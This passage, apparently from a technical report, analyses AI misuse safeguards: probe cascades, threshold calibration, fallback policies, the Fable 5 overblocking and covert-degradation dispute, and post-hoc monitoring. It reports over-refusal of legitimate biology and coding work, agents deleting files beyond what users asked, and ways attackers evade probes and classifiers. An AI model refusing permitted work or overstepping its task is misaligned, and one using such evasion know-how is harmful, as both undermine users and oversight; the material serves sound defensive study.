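*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier still gives −2, the result is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the probe's score prevails. When the probe does not flag an exchange, the answer continues on the basis of the probe's score alone.

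Keeping the weaker check's score after the stronger one has run makes sense because the two go wrong on different exchanges. On the red-teaming data, the probe's scores were less strongly correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of training data. The external classifiers both process the text from scratch, whereas the probe uses numbers that the guarded model computed to write the answer.

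Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks and the system blocks whatever either of them flags. Together they still miss 10% if they miss the same attacks, but only 1% if their mistakes are independent. Real checks fall somewhere in between, and Anthropic averages scores instead of blocking on either flag, but combining checks that make different mistakes still helps. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the Haiku classifier with the other external model, although the probe uses far less compute. Anthropic chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data it used to compare them, which makes all the pairs look slightly better than they are. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

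Another reason to include a probe, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. *Safety Beyond the Interface* similarly argues that an outside attacker cannot see the activations and so cannot easily work around a check on them. This is plausible, but Google DeepMind's results, described below, give some reason for caution.

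### Costs and block rates

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems on cost and on the share of production traffic each one blocked. They set the cost of the older two-classifier system at 100 and express the other costs relative to it.

| System | Relative cost of the safeguards | Traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
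| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row fits the cascade arithmetic well. The team ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores real traffic but does not yet control it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the total should be about 0.055 of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on everything, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. That is roughly an eightfold reduction, which matches what the team reports.

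The shadow deployment flagged 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. An ordinary user whose chemistry homework sets off the probe will almost always still get the answer. A test on red-teaming data suggests that the cascade could use even less compute. In that test, it stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute, which implies that it escalated only about 1% of exchanges. At its production threshold, the probe escalates a considerably larger share.

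The final system blocked slightly more traffic than the two before it, so the table does not show a steady fall in blocking. Its advantages over those two are cost and resistance to attack. The ranking on blocking is also uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, each rate comes from the first week after that system went live, so the rates cover different weeks, and the share of suspicious requests may have changed in between.

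The 3.5 in the cost column is a percentage of the old classifiers' computing, not the model's. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computing if it were applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The Haiku classifier would need the same amount of computing to check traffic for a small, cheap model, so the percentage added would be higher.

### Why 0.38% and 0.073% differ

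The 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues is known for a refusal figure of 0.38%, while the table gives 0.073% for the "last generation". The two numbers measure different systems in different ways. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 conversations. The classifiers in that paper covered only chemical weapons, and the limits for setting their thresholds were loose, allowing them, for example, to wrongly block up to 5% of single-message WildChat conversations.

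The 0.073% is the share of all production traffic that a rebuilt version of that design blocked. It had a smaller output classifier, rules covering four kinds of weapon, and a threshold that limited it to blocking 0.1% of WildChat. Counting queries across all traffic also gives a steadier figure than counting 19 conversations.

In its summary, Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% with the old 0.38% and calls the difference an 87% drop. Measured the same way for both generations, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused, which includes any real attacks the system stopped. False positives could make up anywhere from almost none to nearly all of that 0.05%.

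### Every model needs its own probe

A provider can in principle reuse a text classifier on a new model, since both models produce text, but a probe's weights fit only one model's activations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for training and tuning its activation classifiers, which are similar to probes, separately for each model. Smaller changes to a model could also make a probe less reliable, such as quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly tested a probe on the model it was built for, so they provide little evidence about whether it stays reliable after a routine update.

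Before retraining, a safety team would like to know how many labelled examples it will need. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, looked for a way to predict this. They built six datasets with up to a million labels each, covering truth, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions or requests in material that an agent reads). As in HaloGuard's training data, each example has a close partner. Here the two differ only in the words that decide the label, so a request for help with counterfeit money, for example, is paired with one about stage money.

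Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 openly available models from five families. Their measure of error is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one harmful and one harmless, the wrong way round. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With plenty of labels, the error depends on the size of the guarded model:

*E*(*N*) = *A* · *N*^(−α)

*N* is the number of parameters in billions, and *A* and α are constants that vary with the task and the model family (this α is not the one in the moving average). For a probe that uses Cunningham and colleagues' design to judge whether statements are true, *A* is 0.15 and α is 0.22 on the Qwen2.5 family. Each doubling of the model's size lowers the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion).

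With fewer labels the error is higher, and a second formula gives the difference. For *D* labels,

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

The fraction at the end is how much of the gap between the error from guessing and the lowest possible error remains for the probe to close. For the same family and task, *B* is 3,400. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. More labels hardly help after that, because the lowest possible error for a model of that size is just under 0.10. Larger models need fewer labels, with the 72-billion-parameter model closing half the gap with 240 and the smallest model with 8,200.

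This is encouraging for providers because their models are large, so their probes should improve as the models do. Providers can use the formulas to plan. Wu and Wei fitted them to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The formulas also help providers choose a probe. A simpler design that uses only the last token and one layer gets close to its best performance with fewer labels, but the all-layer design performs better once labels are plentiful.

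Two things limit what a provider can conclude from this. The test used base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The error measure also averages over all possible thresholds, most of which no provider would use. Anthropic's classifiers block about one exchange in a thousand or fewer. A probe can rank pairs well overall and still do badly at such a strict threshold if a small group of harmless requests gets very high scores.

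*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on streaming text often react to sensitive biological terms even when the request is innocent, because they must judge each piece of text before the rest of the context arrives. Its method looks for consistent evidence across segments of text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the paper reports a 35.55% increase in the share of harmful cases caught, compared with strong streaming probes. That false-positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking, but it would be acceptable for the first check in a cascade.

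### Google DeepMind's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings led to probes in public versions of Gemini. The study covers only requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and concentrates on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens, such as a question pasted in with several whole codebases.

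Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones because of how they combine their scores. The table shows the share of long attacks each check missed and the share of long harmless prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
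| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over 900,000 tokens hides a single harmful sentence. Taking the highest score finds the sentence, but a long prompt also gives the probe more chances to produce a high score by accident. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but that alone did not solve the problem. Calculating a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest result worked.

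The 13.6% for the moving-average probe looks worrying because Anthropic's deployed system uses similar smoothing, but that probe is cruder. It uses one layer and was trained without the softmax-weighted loss, which penalizes isolated false alarms. Still, Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, so those results are weak evidence of how their probe performs on an entire codebase.

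Training on long prompts would also fix the problem, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much. The activations for a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory, and moving them in and out takes most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues hit the same bottleneck with stored activations and found it faster to recompute them as needed during training.

Google DeepMind also tested a cascade, but its rule differs from Anthropic's and uses two thresholds. The probe passes everything below the lower threshold and flags everything above the upper one, and a prompted language model classifies the cases in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled those cases, about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on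 everything, which would mean sending Flash far fewer than 8% of prompts. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Under this rule, a high probe score can flag a prompt without a check by another model. Anthropic's rule always runs the Haiku classifier before blocking, which is probably safer when a probe wrongly flags harmless science.

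The results on attacks are mixed. The chosen probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But when another model had rewritten harmful requests to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. This contrast supports the finding that probes and language models make different mistakes. It also counts against any general claim that activations are hard to fool, because disguising a request changes the activations as well as the text. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

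### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers, which take little compute, in July 2026 with two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and uses them for higher-risk cases. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a slower, separate check reviews it. The answer then either resumes or ends. A false alarm from the classifier therefore means a short wait for the user. The pause also makes harmful text less likely to reach the screen before the slower check finishes.

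A pause or a block works only if the software carries it out correctly. During Anthropic's first bug bounty, an error in the serving software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to this error rather than to a weakness in the classifiers.

All three GPT-5.6 models also have a two-tier monitor for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a larger model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules decides which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. Running this kind of reasoning on every conversation would be expensive. OpenAI says in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available model of the same type,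 that such reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

OpenAI's system differs from Anthropic's cascade mainly in what the first tier detects. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first tier detects a subject, while theirs detects attempts to get harmful answers. A nurse's question about a virus would always go to OpenAI's second tier, but would usually not trigger a well-trained probe. A subject filter therefore probably escalates more traffic in the fields it covers. However, a subject is easier to detect than a harmful purpose, and an attacker would have to hide the whole subject to evade the filter.

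OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same checks and a new monitor for misconduct by the model itself. The monitor examines the conversation and an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user asked, such as deleting files without permission. OpenAI applies it to nearly all external use of Astra with tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the user doesn't have to wait for a check at every step, and it can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. However, the agent may already have deleted the files by then.

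## Setting the threshold and choosing what a block does

A provider has to decide how high a classifier must score an exchange before the system acts, and what the system does then. The two decisions depend on each other, because a provider can accept many false alarms if each one delays the user by a few seconds, but very few if each one ends the conversation or closes the account.

### Calibrating on ordinary traffic

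Providers usually set the threshold by running the classifier on a sample of ordinary conversations and choosing a score that only a target share of them exceed. With 100,000 conversations and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. The team can then measure how many known attacks score above it. A small sample makes the threshold imprecise. With 10,000 conversations, the same target depends on the ten highest scores, and another sample of that size could easily have five or fifteen conversations above the same threshold.

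Sharma and colleagues set one threshold for requests and another for answers. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several messages, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

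Moving a threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other, whereas better training can reduce both. The prototype that outsiders attacked in the first bug bounty refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues later trained improved classifiers on the same subject matter that refused about 1.74% and blocked more of the attacks in a sample from the bounty. The attackers had not targeted the improved version, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Even so, cutting refusals this much by moving the threshold alone would have let more attacks through.

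A public collection such as WildChat lets a provider compare systems on the same conversations, but the block rate measured there may not hold on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set several systems to block 0.1% of WildChat, and two of them blocked 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic.

A deployer's traffic can differ far more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chemistry makes up 1% of a provider's traffic, and that the classifier blocks 3% of chemistry questions and 0.02% of everything else. The overall rate is then

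0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.05%

For a chemistry tutoring app, where nine questions in ten are about chemistry, the same classifier at the same threshold gives

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0.02% ≈ 2.7%

The app's users meet more than fifty times as many blocks as the provider's average suggests.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects test results from around the model's launch that show differences of this kind. On an index of economically useful tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 about 8% of the time. It refused about 35% of the long agent tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's own average at launch was under 5% of sessions.

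That average counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If a coding session has 50 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. In practice flags cluster, because one session about biology can set off dozens, so the rate per request could be much higher for the same share of flagged sessions. Long sessions also bring in text the user didn't write. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory.

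### Why most blocks can be wrong

Serious misuse is rare, which greatly affects how likely a blocked exchange is to be harmful. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and compares two settings.

| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic blocked | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Exchanges blocked | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 99 |
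| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 4,905 | 49,901 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The last row follows from a short formula:

share of blocks that are right = (share of traffic that is harmful × share of harm caught) / share of traffic blocked

For the narrow setting, the share of blocks that are correct is 0.00001 × 0.95 / 0.0005 = 0.019, or about 2%. The classifier wrongly blocks only about one harmless exchange in 2,000, but most of its blocks are still wrong because there are so many more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. For half of its blocks to be correct at the same catch rate, it could block only 190 of every 10 million exchanges.

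Going from the narrow setting to the wide one catches four more harmful exchanges and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 11,250 for each extra catch. That tradeoff could be reasonable if the four might help someone build a biological weapon and each wrong block only sends a student to a slightly weaker model, but it would be clearly unreasonable if the four were spam.

A real provider does not know how many harmful exchanges its traffic contains. If the example had 1,000, and the narrow setting caught the same share of them, 19% of its blocks would be correct. Nobody can therefore infer from a block rate alone how many blocked users meant harm.

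A provider that automatically closed an account after every block would be wrong about 98% of the time at the narrow setting. Waiting for a second or third block helps less than it seems to. Repeated blocks separate attackers from casual users quite well, but not from specialists, whose legitimate questions set off more false alarms. Someone with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm on each exchange has about a 1 in 800 chance of two or more in 100 exchanges. A toxicologist whose questions set off the classifier 5% of the time should expect five in the same number of exchanges.

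Blocks are much better as a guide to what a person should review. In the example, an exchange blocked at the narrow setting has about a 1 in 53 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 for all exchanges.

Anthropic does attach one small automatic penalty to some blocks. It normally charges nothing when a classifier stops an API request before the model has written any output. But to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for such requests in three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it had measured few false positives in them. Most blocks in a category could still be wrong if it had hardly any attacks. Even so, a wrongly blocked request of 10,000 tokens costs only ten cents at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input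 tokens.

### The safety margin

A provider that wants to miss very few harmful requests can also block a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin.

Clever wording can lower a harmful request's score, but with the margin that a lower threshold provides, the classifier still catches many requests disguised this way. The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak achieves, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches answers that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor in this sense.

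For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology, it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its newest models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, even though they had not been trained for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

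It is also hard to tell from a biology question why someone is asking it. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for programmers and lawyers as well as biologists.

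This is a fair argument for a temporary margin, as long as the downsides stay within the restricted field. Some also affected work outside it. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A provider can build a margin into the threshold or the rules, but a margin in the threshold is easier to narrow later because a threshold takes moments to change. If the provider trained the classifier on rules that treat nearly all of biology as restricted, raising the threshold will not reliably separate a question about blood-test results from one about virology. The provider will have to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier.

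### What a flag can trigger

Refusal is one of several ways a provider can respond to a flag. The options differ in how much a mistake harms an honest user and how much an attacker can learn from the outcome.

| Action | What the user gets | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | The whole answer | That this wording failed |
| Cut off the stream | Part of an answer | The rest of the answer, and time spent on the fragment | Roughly where the answer set off the classifier |
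| Fall back with notice | A weaker model's answer, labelled as such | Some quality | That this wording failed |
| Alter the answer silently | A worse answer that looks normal | Quality, and possibly harm from relying on the answer | Very little |
| Only log | The full answer | Nothing at once, though someone may later read the exchange | Nothing |

Fallback with notice suits a model whose danger comes from abilities other models lack. If Opus 4.8 can't give an attacker much help, letting it answer reduces safety very little. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called an Opus answer a far better experience than a refusal, and Vals AI's published results support this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must have stopped around 40% of the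 questions, and Opus 4.8 evidently got most of those right.

The difference in quality shows on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, compared with 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much diversion lowers quality.

A single false alarm can also affect more than one answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users who would rather rephrase a question than accept another model's answer can turn switching off, and a flag then pauses the conversation. On the API, if a deployer has turned on automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again, but harmless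 follow-up questions also get weaker answers. If the weaker model is overloaded, the deployer receives the original refusal.

Falling back to a weaker model makes no sense if that model could do the same harm. Anthropic decides for each model and category whether to hand a request over or decline it, and recommends no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

Logging alone does not block anything, but it lets a provider test a threshold before applying it to users, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their shadow deployment.

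### The safeguards that users could not see

Silent alteration caused the most serious dispute over Fable 5's safeguards. The model came out on 9 June 2026 with visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology and hidden ones on requests about developing frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's examples of such development work, which include building the software that trains a model across many machines and designing chips for machine learning.

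The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, rather than hand the requests to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or switching in a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It had disclosed the policy only deep in a 319-page document, and it would not notify users whose answers it weakened.

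Anthropic gave separate reasons for the restriction and for the secrecy. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that critics suspected Anthropic had a commercial motive and did not want its models to help competitors.

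Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement from its developer account, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request after each notice until the notices stop, so the safeguard has to cover many variations, which takes time to get right. Anthropic said that it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

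Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics, including AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science" and therefore "anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

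Secrecy also makes false positives more harmful and harder to correct. A researcher who receives a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who receives a quietly weakened answer may build on it or publish an incorrect measurement of the model. Users cannot report a mistake they cannot detect, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives. The point about probing is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which Anthropic had accepted visible safeguards from the start. The main benefit of secrecy in this case was an earlier release.

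Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Any increase may have been temporary, since by September this was one of the three categories with few enough false positives for Anthropic to charge for blocked requests.

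The reversal made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Howard's complaint about unequal access applies to a visible block as much as to a hidden one.

### Complaints about overblocking, and the August change

Fable 5's visible blocks also drew complaints. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* warns that repeated false positives can lead security teams, researchers and developers to invent workarounds and waste time working out whether the model or its safeguards are at fault. The news site Silicon Canals pointed out that a model sold as a leader in scientific research could not explain what a prion is without handing the question to a weaker model. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained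 that the safeguards got in the way of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic did not dispute that it was blocking too much. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The company promised to reduce false positives in biology and said approved researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

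Anthropic made its main change in biology in early August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable 5, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks.

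Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The change therefore helped patients and students much more than working biologists. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) noted that users had also reported sessions stopping mid-task.

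The 85% is a fall in how often the classifier acts, and it does not measure how many more harmful requests get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a miss rate for either version. Its descriptions of the figure also vary. In August it applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next model, applies it only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second measure would leave out blocked professional research, the likely source of many remaining complaints.

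In September, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from a policy change rather than better classification, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing or scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models. Anthropic has two verification programmes for professionals who need those abilities, but in September it had enrolled only the first participants in the life-sciences programme and had not yet added its most capable models to the cybersecurity programme.

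## Finding misuse after the answer has been sent

After an answer has been sent, the provider can run a slower, more capable model, compare conversations, and look for kinds of misuse that its classifiers' rules don't cover. It can also tolerate more false alarms, because a wrong flag takes up a reviewer's time without interrupting the user.

### From single conversations to whole accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads. A classifier that scores each click separately cannot distinguish the two.

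In February 2025, Anthropic published a method for monitoring the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, compressing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images into a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then read all of one user's summaries together and write a report on the overall pattern. The report cites typical interactions for a reviewer to check and assigns any harmful behaviour to a severity tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to choose which accounts a person should review.

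The summarising model gets a list of harms to look for and an instruction to flag anything plainly harmful that the list leaves out. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms might well have missed them.

All of this depends on the summaries being right. Anthropic's staff compared a sample of summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Reports on whole accounts are harder to grade because they contain more inference, so the team checked them against the original interactions during actual reviews.

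Grouping by account doesn't help much when one operation uses many accounts. To find such operations, Anthropic groups conversations from many users into topic clusters, and its investigators compare an account's activity with typical usage to find sudden spikes. They also check their findings against outside data, such as industry reports and public code, and watch hacker forums.

### What random sampling can find

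A provider with no automatic scoring could still have people read exchanges at random. If it reads a share *r* of all exchanges, and a harmful campaign consists of *n* exchanges, then

chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

When *r* is 1 in 1,000, the chance that someone reads at least one exchange from a campaign is 39% for a campaign of 500 exchanges and 95% for one of 3,000. But that exchange may look harmless by itself, like the single click. If only one in twenty of the campaign's exchanges looks suspicious alone, the effective rate drops to 1 in 20,000.

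| Size of campaign | Someone reads at least one exchange | Someone reads at least one that looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 500 exchanges | 39% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 exchanges | 95% | 14% |

To get even these modest chances, a provider with ten million exchanges a day would have to read 10,000 of them daily. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about 21 people. Raising the first figure in the table from 39% to 95% would mean reading about one exchange in 167, which would take about 125 people.

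Targeted sampling makes better use of the same reading time. Suppose the provider spends half of its 10,000 daily readings on the 1% of exchanges with the highest automatic scores, which lets it read one in twenty of them. If 100 of the campaign's 500 exchanges are in that group, the chance of reading at least one rises to over 99%, and that exchange is also more likely to look suspicious. A campaign whose exchanges all score low becomes harder to find, because only half of the readings go to the rest of the traffic and the provider has only a 22% chance of reading any of the campaign's exchanges.

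That is a good reason to keep some of the sample random. Random reading is a poor way to find a particular campaign, but it is the only direct check on what the scoring misses. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, then by the same formula the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged exchanges are harmful. That may be reassuring enough for spam, but it is nearly useless for weapons, since 1 in 1,000 of ten million exchanges a day is still 10,000.

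### How self-assessment works

Targeted sampling needs a score for every exchange, and running a capable model over all stored traffic costs a lot. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a cheaper way that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude returns a compact assessment with these parts:

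- whether the user asked for something that could be harmful, for example something the usage policy forbids
- the category of harm
- a score for how urgently a person should look at the conversation
- whether Claude declined to help
- one sentence giving the reason for these judgements

A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that users do not see this step and that the assessment is not included in the rest of the conversation, so it cannot affect Claude's later answers.

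The method takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. Claude needs to process only the new instruction and write the assessment, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, often along with a long set of rules. 凤凰网 reports that the assessment is about ten tokens long and adds under 2% to the computing. Ten tokens would hardly fit both the coded part and a sentence of explanation, so that count may cover only the coded part. Cunningham and colleagues' probe cascade adds even less, roughly 1% on a large model, but its rules cover only weapons and its output includes no reasons.

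Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages, according to 凤凰网. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to many conversations and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude only on the assessments, not on the conversations before them, so that it would not learn to imitate the harmful parts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Claude wrote its own assessments and was rewarded for using the correct format, flagging the right conversations, choosing the right category and subcategory, reporting refusals correctly, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

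On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was also a model, working from written instructions, so these percentages measure agreement between two models and do not reflect misuse that both missed.

凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest model caught about 16% at the same false-positive rate and the largest about 96%. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's result, so the two tests probably used different conversations. The improvement with size is useful to a provider, because misuse of its most capable models could do the most damage. A deployer running a small model can't expect the method to work nearly as well.

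Another experiment tested whether Claude could recognise harms that were missing from its training for this task. Anthropic removed all the examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud, and the catch rate for the missing category hardly fell, staying at 80% or more for fraud. Claude must have been relying on a general understanding of harm, since it had no examples of the category to match. But any large model's original training covers cyberattacks and fraud, so a kind of misuse that nobody has yet written about would be a harder test.

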